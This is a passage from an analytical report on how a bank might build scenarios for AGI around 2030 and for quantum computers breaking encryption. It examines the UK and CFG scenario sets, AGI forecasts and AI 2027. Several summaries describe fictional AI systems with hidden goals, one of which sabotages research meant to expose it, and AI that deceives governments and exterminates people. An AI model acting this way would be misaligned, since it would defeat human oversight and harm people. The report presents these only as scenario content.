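Experts then voted for five of the thirteen. There are 1,287 ways to choose five from thirteen, so the vote shaped the final set at least as much as the consistency checks did. GO-Science wanted scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". That is reasonable for a workshop, where five similar stories would waste everyone's time, but it can exclude useful scenarios. A bank could compare two futures that differ only in how fast firms adopt AI to see what faster adoption does to its loans, but a voter looking for variety would discard one of them. A future that most experts consider likely but dull is also at a disadvantage.

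GO-Science also decided in advance to leave out any largely benign scenario. It had excluded new UK government action so that officials could test their own policies against the scenarios, and most of the experts thought AI would need such action to turn out well. The five scenarios range from "AI Disappoints", in which progress is slower than investors hoped, to "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", in which one system may have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully. All five go badly because of this selection rule, so they don't show how likely AI is to go badly.

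### Scores and stories in the 2026 update

In June 2026 GO-Science replaced the set, working with the UK's AI Security Institute and technology department. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the five uncertainties with small changes and adds a sixth by separating job losses from AI use, because a firm can use AI widely without dismissing anyone. As in 2023, each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every axis.

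Six axes with five points each allow 15,625 combinations. GO-Science says it used the same method as in 2023 but doesn't say how many combinations it screened this time. It traces four of the five scenarios back to the earlier set. The team added the fifth, "Augmented Growth", to better balance risks and opportunities. The update looks more like a revision of the existing scenarios than a new search through the combinations.

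| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the headings of the narratives, but an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, so the authors evidently treated the numbers as approximate. The scale covers only what they consider plausible by 2030, and even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026. Whether a high score is desirable depends on the variable. A 5 for security means fewer malfunctions and less misuse, while a 5 for displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers.

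In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and firms keep AI under close control. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but anyone can download models almost as good as the best, which helps both small businesses and criminals. The two scenarios that score 3 for capability show more clearly how scores are turned into stories, because their AI systems are nearly identical. In both, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does.

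In Transformation Economy, the score of 1 for access becomes a market in which two US companies have almost all the customers. A score of 5 for adoption means that other firms rush to use those companies' systems, and a 4 for displacement means that they use them mostly to replace people. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs and the rest spend less, while profits flow abroad, so the UK economy grows more slowly even though its firms are more productive. In Augmented Growth, dangerous accidents have already pushed allied governments to agree safety standards, and law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Companies use AI to produce more with the staff they have, and wages rise.

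This comparison is probably the most useful part of the set for the bank. The bank's story about empty offices and failing mortgages belongs in Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, the AI is the same but the bank's borrowers have rising salaries, so the bank could not judge whether to worry about those loans from a forecast of AI capability alone.

The Take-Off scenario includes much that its scores don't specify. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading system has hidden goals that it acquired in training, and the US and China are racing too hard to deal with the warning signs. Unemployment is above recession levels, yet the economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom because wealthy owners spend heavily and companies invest. Displacement scores 5 in Take-Off and 4 in Transformation Economy, where growth is weak. No axis measures growth,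 so the difference comes from economic reasoning added to the scores, which may be right but can't be recovered from the table.

Scenarios with the same score can also rest on different assumptions. Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 for adoption. But in GO-Science's economic annex, about half of businesses adopt AI at the pace of smartphone adoption in Augmented Growth, while most adopt it at an unprecedented pace in Take-Off.

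GO-Science acknowledges several limits. Shortages of energy, data or computing power might hold AI back in more futures than the stories suggest, and public trust could be one of the main influences on how widely people adopt AI. The stories focus more on job losses than on the quality of the jobs that remain. One of the sources for AI capability, the time horizons that the research organisation METR measures, mainly covers software work and other tasks with checkable answers. GO-Science also declines to say how likely any scenario is.

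### Capable AI that few firms use

GO-Science says it also generally assumes that more capable AI will be adopted more widely, because reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. For a lender, this may be the most important assumption. In the table, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5.

The 2023 set contained an exception, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability but only 2 for use because powerful open-source models had proved too erratic and too easy to misuse. The 2026 set merged it into Take-Off, where adoption is 4, so no scenario now combines high capability with low use. The 2026 document acknowledges that this combination could still happen if access is restricted or if laws, habits and slow organisations hold back adoption. Its annex provides some evidence for this. AI already outperformed experts in certain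 fields by 2026, yet only about one in four UK firms used it, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did.

If AGI arrived in 2030 and the bank's corporate clients adopted it unevenly over a decade, few office tenants would have left by the end of that year. A bank that had rushed to sell its office loans would have done so unnecessarily, or at least too early. Its loans to data centres might be in more trouble, because their owners had borrowed expecting customers who were not yet buying. In the UK scenarios, AI companies suffer a market correction only in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, where the technology progresses more slowly. A bank that used only these scenarios would never test an AI crash in a world where AI works extremely well. It might also miss a security problem, since criminals don't have to go through corporate procurement and could be using the new systems years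 before the bank's suppliers do.

An exercise that reuses another's scenarios can have the same gap. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it assumed high AI capability and chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. All three have high adoption in the original set, although it is easy to imagine a health service with excellent AI that hospitals are slow to use.

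The bank can fill the gap itself by taking Transformation Economy, lowering adoption from 5 to 2 and rewriting whatever no longer fits. This would also give it a pair of scenarios starting from a single change, adoption. Any two of the five published scenarios differ on at least five of the six axes.

### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used morphological analysis to build five scenarios, which it published in July 2025. It started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions. Some are about the technology, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether anyone knows how to make very advanced AI share its developer's goals. Others are about power, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, or whether the US and China have both launched huge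 projects to beat each other.

CFG wanted factors that were as independent as possible, so it left out job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. A year later, GO-Science gave jobs their own axis. Both choices make sense for their readers, since CFG was writing mainly for people who make policy on advanced AI. A bank would need to give jobs their own axis too, because repayment of its mortgages depends on whether borrowers keep their jobs.

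Nine two-valued factors give 512 combinations. CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. They became five scenarios with two endings each:

- **The Plateau:** progress stalls, and either investment cools or cyberattacks spread.
- **Big AI:** a few companies dominate, and the endings are "The Agent Economy" and "Silicon Blackmail".
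- **Diplomacy:** a serious accident in 2027 or 2028 slows development, and leads to lasting controls or an unstable pause.
- **Arms Race:** the US and China compete until war breaks out over Taiwan, or settle into a long rivalry.
- **Take-Off:** AI automates its own development, and people either benefit enormously or lose control.

Twenty experts commented on CFG's drafts in writing and in online discussions. CFG excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation to limit commercial influence, whereas GO-Science's advisers and reviewers in 2026 included people from Google DeepMind and IBM. People in industry know things that academics don't, so neither policy is obviously better. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but it added the long rivalry after reviewers argued that states might act more cautiously. The group was not a wholly independent check, because it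 included members of the AI Futures Project, whose projections of computing power CFG used as an upper bound for its own.

CFG also attached numbers to the stories. The computing power behind the largest training run at first grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in The Plateau and 3.5 a year in Take-Off. CFG chose these rates to fit the stories, so its graphs illustrate them but aren't evidence for them.

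### What a judgement of consistency rests on

CFG published several of the combinations it discarded, with reasons, which makes its judgements easier to examine than the UK's. Only some of the reasons concern consistency. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse, although it says they are not unlikely. It found misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted fewer scenarios. (The code printed beside this explanation describes open models with failing safeguards, which is the case CFG meant to keep.) A bank that treated the remaining futures as the full range of possibilities would conclude that powerful open models always lead to large-scale misuse.

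Another ban depends on how a narrow lead is defined. CFG ruled out combining a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless there was an international agreement. In its list of factors, CFG defines a narrow lead as less than a year, which conflicts with an American company being a year ahead of everyone. But when explaining the ban, CFG defines the same factor as a lead of at least a year, which is compatible with a clear front-runner. The ban fixes three of nine answers, so it covers 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and an eighth of the possible futures therefore depends on which definition the team had in mind.

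CFG also considered an arms race unrealistic unless AI had begun to automate AI research, because governments would otherwise see too little at stake. GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario nearly contradicts this. In it, AI speeds up research without fully automating it, yet the world still splits into American and Chinese spheres, with frequent state cyberattacks and a conflict in East Asia. The two teams define rivalry and automation differently, so the contradiction isn't exact, but competent people evidently disagree about which outcomes can occur together.

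The causal links between axes are often too loose to show whether a pair of outcomes is implausible. GO-Science's glossary says that axes should be independent of each other, yet its annex lists ways in which each one affects the others. If the axes had no influence on each other, no pair would be implausible and the consistency check would discard nothing. Many of the listed effects can also run in either direction. Weak security might drive countries apart or frighten them into cooperating, and GO-Science uses both possibilities, with cooperation out of fear in Augmented Growth and rivalry in Take-Off. A pair should be ruled out only if nobody can tell a believable story in which both outcomes hold, and this is true of few pairs.

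CFG says that it does not offer its approach as "a universally replicable method or an academic framework", and that it may not suit other studies. These limits apply to the technique in general, because two teams with the same factors would get the same 512 combinations but would probably forbid different pairs and write different stories. A bank building its own set can record each forbidden pair with the reason and the name of the person who proposed it. If AGI without a quantum computer was forbidden because one engineer thought it implausible, a later panel can see that and allow the pair again.

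## What a scenario of AGI by 2030 claims

Two people can picture the same world in 2030 and disagree about whether it contains AGI, because they use the term differently. Suppose an AI company has built a system that does most office work as well as people do but hasn't released it, so almost every office worker still has a job. An engineer on the bank's panel might say that AGI has arrived, while a labour economist might say it hasn't. Before the bank uses "AGI by 2030" in a scenario, it needs to know how the writer defines AGI, whether the system only has to exist or must also have changed the economy, and what the date refers to. It also needs to know whether the writer is assuming the event, calling it possible or predicting it.

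### Definition, stage, date and status

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions of AGI. Language models largely drafted this RAND review, and the researchers then checked it. The economic definition, from OpenAI's charter, refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying how much "most" is. A stricter definition requires AI to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another requires only that AI automate nearly all of the work of developing better AI. A system could meet that definition early and still be of little use in other work, such as mortgage processing. "Transformative AI" is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so a system can't qualify until those changes have happened.

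Hendrycks and colleagues, whom the RAND review cites, define AGI by scoring AI against a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with severe weaknesses in long-term memory. A system with such uneven abilities could do much of an analyst's job and still fall short of AGI.

Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages. A capability exists once someone, probably at the company that developed it, has a system that can do the work. Deployment follows when firms build the capability into widely used products and routines. Transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power. But a software company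 can offer a new product to everyone at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Say the bank's panel writes two scenarios, both using the economic definition and both titled "AGI by 2030".

| | Laboratory scenario | Labour-market scenario |
|---|---|---|
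| Event by the end of 2030 | A company builds the first AGI | AGI has pushed up unemployment |
| When AGI first exists | Late 2030 | 2027 |
| Office tenants | Still paying rent | Leaving as their leases end |
| Mortgage borrowers | Still in work | Falling behind on payments |
| What the bank can still do | Change its lending before losses begin | Limit losses that have already begun |

The labour-market scenario needs AGI about three years earlier, so a panel member could accept the laboratory scenario and reasonably reject this one.

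Dates also change as people repeat them. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* puts the arrival of AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work "plausibly between 2030-2040, or even earlier". Shortening this to "AGI by 2030" presents the start of the range as the latest date.

The word "plausibly" gives the same range the status of a possibility. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) likewise presents the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios as plausible futures, and the UK government gives no probability for its Take-Off scenario. A bank that uses AGI in 2030 as the premise of a stress test is assuming the event rather than predicting it, so it needs no evidence that the event is likely.

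Some critics doubt that the arrival of AGI would be an event that can be dated. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no particular level of AI capability would prove success beyond doubt, as a nuclear explosion does for a weapons project, and that reaching AGI would have no immediate impact. The claim about impact is a forecast about adoption and could prove wrong. The point about capability levels is harder to dismiss because eight definitions of AGI are in use. A bank can avoid the problem by writing its premise without the term, for example "by the end of 2030, AI does half of the work of our corporate clients' accountants".

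### Where the dates come from

Dates quoted for AGI usually come from a survey, a forecasting website, a model or a statement by someone who runs an AI company. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports answers it collected in April and May from a panel of experts and from "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-range questions. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, combines the answers of about 1,800 people on one AGI question and 1,900 on another.

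The AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, publishes its members' estimates. One member, Eli Lifland, described them in AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview recorded early that year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target for automating the company's research. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026) reports probabilities from Jack Clark of Anthropic.

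| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, latest survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car and does well in knowledge and coding tests | October 2032 |
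| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes an easier Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics test, and plays an old video game | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo | AI beats top experts at practically all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland | The same | 2035 |
| Jack Clark | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 60 per cent by the end of 2028 |
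| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |

The dates from the surveys, Metaculus and the AI Futures Project are medians, so the event is as likely to come before the date as after it. The panel's 2050 date is conditional on most of the panel agreeing, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 per cent, although medians from different questions don't combine exactly. A risk officer who tells the board that experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050 would therefore be overstating the panel's view.

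More demanding events tend to have later dates, but differences in definition don't fully explain the differences in dates. Kokotajlo's event is about as demanding as the panel's, yet his date is twenty years earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

The wording of a forecasting question can matter as much as its substance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, but they are 69 years apart, a far larger gap than the one between the panel and Metaculus. Much of the 69-year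 gap probably comes from asking people to think about "occupations" instead of "tasks". Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the need for deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

Leaders of AI laboratories generally give the earliest dates for AGI. By April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted it within five years, and by early 2026 leaders at such companies were saying one to four years. They see systems that nobody outside their companies has tested, but they also raise money from investors who would like AGI to be near. A target such as OpenAI's describes what the company is trying to do without giving a probability of success.

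Most of these dates have moved closer. The Metaculus median for general AI was about 2070 in 2020. AI Impacts' median went from 2060 in its 2022 survey to 2047 a year later and has since reached 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. However, an analysis of older predictions found that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they make the prediction. AI Impacts' 2042 and the panel's 2050 both fit that pattern, at 16 and 24 years from 2026. A bank can defend 2030 as a serious possibility on these figures, but it would be wrong to present it as the consensus.

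### Seven doublings from two days to a year

Several of the early dates rest on METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system can complete at a given success rate. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated that its time horizon at a 50% success rate was at least 16 hours, or about two working days. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, would take about seven doublings.

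| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time for seven doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 20 months | November 2027 |
| 4 months | Later estimates, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute | 28 months | July 2028 |
| 7 months | METR's trend for 2019 to 2025 | 49 months | April 2030 |

All three dates fall before the end of 2030, so even the slowest trend seems to support a scenario of AGI by then. However, METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An error in the starting point would not matter much by itself. If the true figure in March 2026 was 8 hours, the trend would need one more doubling, which would add three to seven months. The more serious problem is that METR can no longer tell clearly whether the trend is continuing, and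 the calculation assumes that it is.

The 50 per cent success rate also matters, because a bank would not give a year-long project to a contractor who fails half the time. If a system's horizon at 80 per cent success is a fifth of its horizon at 50 per cent, reaching 2,000 hours at 80 per cent takes another log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 doublings. That adds about 7, 9 or 16 months in the three cases and moves the date on the slowest trend to August 2031.

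Even a 2,000-hour horizon at 80 per cent success would not be AGI, because METR's tasks are mostly software and other work with checkable answers. The bank's commercial lenders spend much of their year persuading struggling borrowers to sell assets or judging whether founders are telling the truth, and nobody can mark that work automatically. Most economically valuable work also includes a good deal of manual labour.

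The measure can also understate AI's abilities. METR times people who finish a task and largely leaves out those who fail. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, gives the example of tasks that one person in 10,000 can finish in an hour. An AI system that succeeds at 30 per cent of these tasks has a 50 per cent horizon of less than an hour, although it outperforms nearly everyone. A time horizon is therefore a reasonable indicator of how quickly AI is improving at a certain kind of work, but the bank needs a separate argument to draw conclusions about AGI from it.

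### The story told in AI 2027

The best-known attempt to supply that argument is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, who leads the group, used to work at OpenAI. He and his co-authors held about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started over. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Unlike the UK government or the Centre for Future Generations, the team said its goal was "predictive accuracy".

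The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month as it concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By late 2026 AI has taken some jobs, and junior software engineers are struggling to find work. China steals OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies of it.

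| Date in the story | Leading system | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

These multipliers apply only to improvements in algorithms, which the authors credit with about half of normal progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI researchers can't speed up in the same way. If algorithms improve ten times as fast in June 2027, overall progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast as normal, close to the authors' "about 5x".

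In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3. By September a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person. It has also acquired goals that differ from its developers', and staff find signs that it is sabotaging research that might expose this. An employee leaks the evidence to the New York Times in October. A joint committee of company and government representatives must then choose whether to continue, while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

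In the "race" ending, the committee continues development. By December 2027, AI systems are much better than the best people at every cognitive task, and in 2028 they begin to direct a vast build-up of robots and factories. The United States and China agree to hand authority to a jointly designed AI, unaware that both sides' systems are working against them. In 2030, once the AI systems no longer need people, they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee accepts a delay of a few months, and OpenBrain switches to a safer design that turns out to work. People survive, though a small group may hold enormous power.

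RAND's three stages come close together in this scenario. OpenBrain has its superhuman coder in March 2027, the public gets a capable AI remote worker in July, and the physical economy changes from 2028. A bank that accepts its capability dates but expects corporate clients to adopt AI over a decade needs a different scenario.

### The forecasting model and its critics

The team published forecasts alongside the story but did not derive the story from them. Lifland told AXRP that the forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. The story's timing roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024. His median had moved later by the time of publication in April 2025, but the team kept the dates because changing them would have meant a great deal of rewriting. The 2027 date therefore reflected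 one person's earlier judgement rather than a model's output, though the team still considered 2027 among the most likely years.

The forecast has two main steps. Lifland and his colleagues extended METR's trend to estimate when AI would reach the time horizon needed to automate coding, then estimated how long it would take to get from there to AI that outperforms everyone at everything. Both steps depend heavily on judgement. Lifland says that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an AI system must be to replace a company's programmers. For the second step, the authors thought events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than in the story. If the progress the story fits into 2027 took five times as long, it would last until the end of 2031.

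The most disputed assumption is that each doubling of the time horizon will take less time than the one before. Lifland reasons that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite, and a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. He also expects that a system able to finish a hundred-year project would need few new skills to finish a five-hundred-year one. In the original model he gave accelerating growth a 45 per cent weight, the same as steady doubling, and he has since raised it to about 90 per cent.

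The forecast date depends heavily on how much each doubling shortens. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so from March 2026 the horizon becomes infinite in July 2029. If each doubling is only 1 per cent shorter, they take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 400 months, and the date is July 2059. Yet the first seven doublings take about 21 months at 10 per cent and 27 at 1 per cent, so early data do little to show which curve is right. The group's model measures progress against computing power and better algorithms instead of calendar time, but it has the same problem. Lifland set the rate partly by his own judgment of how hard various jumps in task length would be, and gave some weight to how well the curve fitted past data.

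In this calculation, starting from a horizon of 16 minutes instead of 16 hours would give the same date, provided the next doubling still took four months. A pseudonymous critic, titotal, made a version of this objection in 2025, arguing that the accelerating curve produced early dates almost regardless of where it began and had little evidence behind it. Lifland says titotal made some good points, which led the team to adjust the model, and he credits another critic, Peter Johnson, with finding errors. The team moved the model's median back by 1.5 years in July 2025 and later replaced a graph it had drawn incorrectly. Lifland rejects nearly all of titotal's arguments against this sort of exercise, arguing that a concrete scenario gives other people something to correct.

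That defence is fair for the story, and the team did correct its errors in public, but it doesn't answer the objection to the date. If a small change in a parameter that nobody can yet measure moves the result by thirty years, the model can show that 2027 or 2030 is possible under stated assumptions, but it provides little independent support for either year.

Other doubts concern the story's ending. Lifland puts the chance that AI with hostile goals would kill everyone at less than 50 per cent, since such systems would give up little by keeping people alive. He adds that many of the authors put it close to 50 per cent when they wrote the story. He recalls giving only about a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the particular goals that the AI acquires in the story. Specific details like these were unlikely to come true, though vivid detail can make a story more convincing. Filan raised the possibility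 that many AI systems with different aims would trade with one another and preserve human property rights, because each would fear that a more capable successor might take its own property. Lifland replied that he had not thought much about a future with so many competing systems, and that it seemed less likely if AI improved very quickly.

### How the dates have fared

Because the authors made dated predictions, they could grade them. They estimated that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. Later estimates were higher, at 75 per cent and 70 to 90 per cent. Stretching the story's timetable from April 2025 gives a rough idea of what these estimates imply.

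| Pace compared with the story | Superhuman coder | AI far better than people at everything |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90 per cent | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75 per cent | November 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65 per cent | March 2028 | May 2029 |

Every row ends before 2030, but the grades cover the part of the story its authors considered easiest to predict. They wrote the 2025 and 2026 sections largely by extending existing trends. From 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up its own development, and a good result for 2025 is little evidence that this will happen. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) credits the scenario with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026. He is grading his own work, though the story does have a section on coding automation for those months.

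The authors' medians for AGI moved later over the same period, according to what Lifland told AXRP.

| | Early 2024 | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland | Mid-2030s | 2031 | 2035 |

Lifland moved his estimate earlier after METR published its trend, then later again, to roughly where it had started. He expected to move it earlier once more, perhaps to 2034, because of new models and Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. The group published a further update in April 2026. A bank that revised its strategy each time would have done so several times in two years without learning much about its loans.

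Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected AGI in 2027, or at least thought it as likely as not by then. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. An invented forecast shows how the most likely year and the median can differ.

| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
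| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 12% | 36% |
| 2029 | 9% | 45% |
| 2030 | 7% | 52% |
| Later or never | 48% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2030, so 2030 is the median. A forecaster with these beliefs gives a 76 per cent chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland's forecasts have a similar long tail because he expects spending on computing power and the number of researchers to grow much more slowly in the 2030s if AGI hasn't arrived by then. In early 2026 he and Kokotajlo still placed their most likely year around 2028 or 2029, and Kokotajlo gave a 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

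The running total is more useful to the bank than either date because it shows how likely AGI is before a ten-year office loan matures. The most likely year could stay the same even if the chance of AGI by 2030 halved.

### AI 2040 is a proposal

On 9 July 2026 the group published another scenario whose title could be misread in the same way. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is subtitled "Plan A", and the authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China make a verifiable deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the document as a call to slow down. The thirteen-year gap between the two scenarios' titles does not mean that the authors moved their forecast back by thirteen years. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* quotes them as saying that AI companies will probably build systems smarter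 than people within one to ten years.

The two works also treat governments differently. *AI 2027* tried to predict what officials would do, and did not recommend even its slowdown ending. *AI 2040* has the American government act as its authors hope it would. A reader who commented on the announcement objected that the plan leaves out an obvious alternative, a government takeover of the AI companies. That omission would be a flaw in a forecast, but in a proposal it matters mainly if the reader is right that a deal with China can't coexist with private ownership of the AI companies, because the plan would then need a takeover to work.

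In the new story, AI starts to affect the economy before 2040. Only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. On the economic definition, AGI would have arrived years before 2040, and a bank whose mortgages depend on salaries would be in difficulty even though the plan had worked.

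## Scenarios for the year quantum computers break encryption

Unlike for AGI, there is an agreed test for whether a quantum computer can break the bank's encryption, which is whether it can recover a secret key. The bank can also work out most of the consequences of a break from facts about itself, such as how long its records stay sensitive.

### What would break and what would survive

Public-key cryptography gives each party a pair of keys, one published and one secret. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the secret key from the published one. Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption* names RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve systems as the methods that would fail.

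Symmetric encryption, in which both sides already share one secret key, would largely survive, as would hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint. The known quantum attacks on both are far weaker, and longer keys or fingerprints make up for them. If the bank encrypts an archive with a symmetric key that never leaves its vault, the archive stays secret. The National's *US failure to prepare for rise of quantum computers could be 'catastrophic'* (2026) therefore overstates the threat when it describes machines "capable of breaking just about any encryption".

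Most encrypted traffic uses both public-key and symmetric cryptography. When a customer logs in, the browser and the bank's server use a public-key method to agree on a fresh symmetric key, then encrypt the session with it. An eavesdropper who records everything can't read it today. Once a suitable quantum computer exists, the eavesdropper can work out the symmetric key from the recorded opening exchange and decrypt the rest. Security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Replacing the bank's cryptography in 2030 can't protect a session that someone copied in 2026.

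### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the problem to three quantities. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years migration takes, and z the number of years until the machine exists. The data are exposed if

x + y > z

Suppose the bank has records that must stay secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to migrate and expects the machine in 12. Since 10 + 7 is five more than 12, some records are exposed for up to five years. If the bank starts in January 2027, it finishes in January 2034, and the machine arrives in January 2039. A record sent just before the migration ends must stay secret until January 2044, but an eavesdropper can read it from 2039. Records sent in 2027 and 2028 are safe because they stop being sensitive before the machine arrives. Those sent from 2029 to 2033 are exposed for part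 of the time they must stay secret.

The bank would have to migrate in two years to close the gap by speed alone. It is more practical to apply the inequality to each kind of data and start with the systems that hold the longest-lived secrets. Card details that expire in three years are safe even if they are migrated last, since 3 + 7 = 10. Records that must stay secret for 30 years are already exposed if someone has copied them, because x alone exceeds z. techUK's *Preparing your cryptography for post-quantum computing* offers some reassurance, noting that most organisations have far less long-lived data than they expect.

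The inequality also assumes that someone is copying the traffic and will use scarce, expensive time on a quantum computer to decrypt it. This is more likely to be true of a foreign ministry's messages than of data from most everyday bank accounts.

### Why forged signatures need a different calculation

Nobody can forge a signature until the quantum computer exists, and a forgery then works only on systems that still accept the old kind of signature. For a login or a payment instruction, which a system checks once, x drops out and the bank is exposed only if y > z. With the same figures, y is 7 and z is 12, so the bank finishes five years early. However, y doesn't end until the last old certificate has expired or the bank has revoked it. *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that a system generally won't have quantum-secure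 authentication before then.

Some devices can't be updated to reject old signatures, because the manufacturer built the key that checks them into the hardware. For these devices, working life replaces x. If the bank installs its last cash machine of this kind in year 7 and keeps it for ten years, the machine will accept forged software updates from year 12 to year 17.

Digitally signed documents are also at risk. A loan agreement signed in 2026 may matter in court in 2050, by which time someone could forge a different agreement with the same date. The bank can guard against this by adding a post-quantum signature and timestamp to the original while the old signature is still trustworthy, but it has no similar remedy for encrypted data that someone has already copied.

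An early machine may also be more useful for forgery than for decryption. The *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, from Canada's Global Risk Institute, which studies financial risk, defines the machine as one that breaks RSA-2048, a common type of key, in 24 hours. At that rate, an attacker could read about 365 recorded sessions a year, since most web connections now use a fresh key each time. Breaking the key that signs the bank's mobile app would also take a day, and could let the attacker send a false update to every customer.

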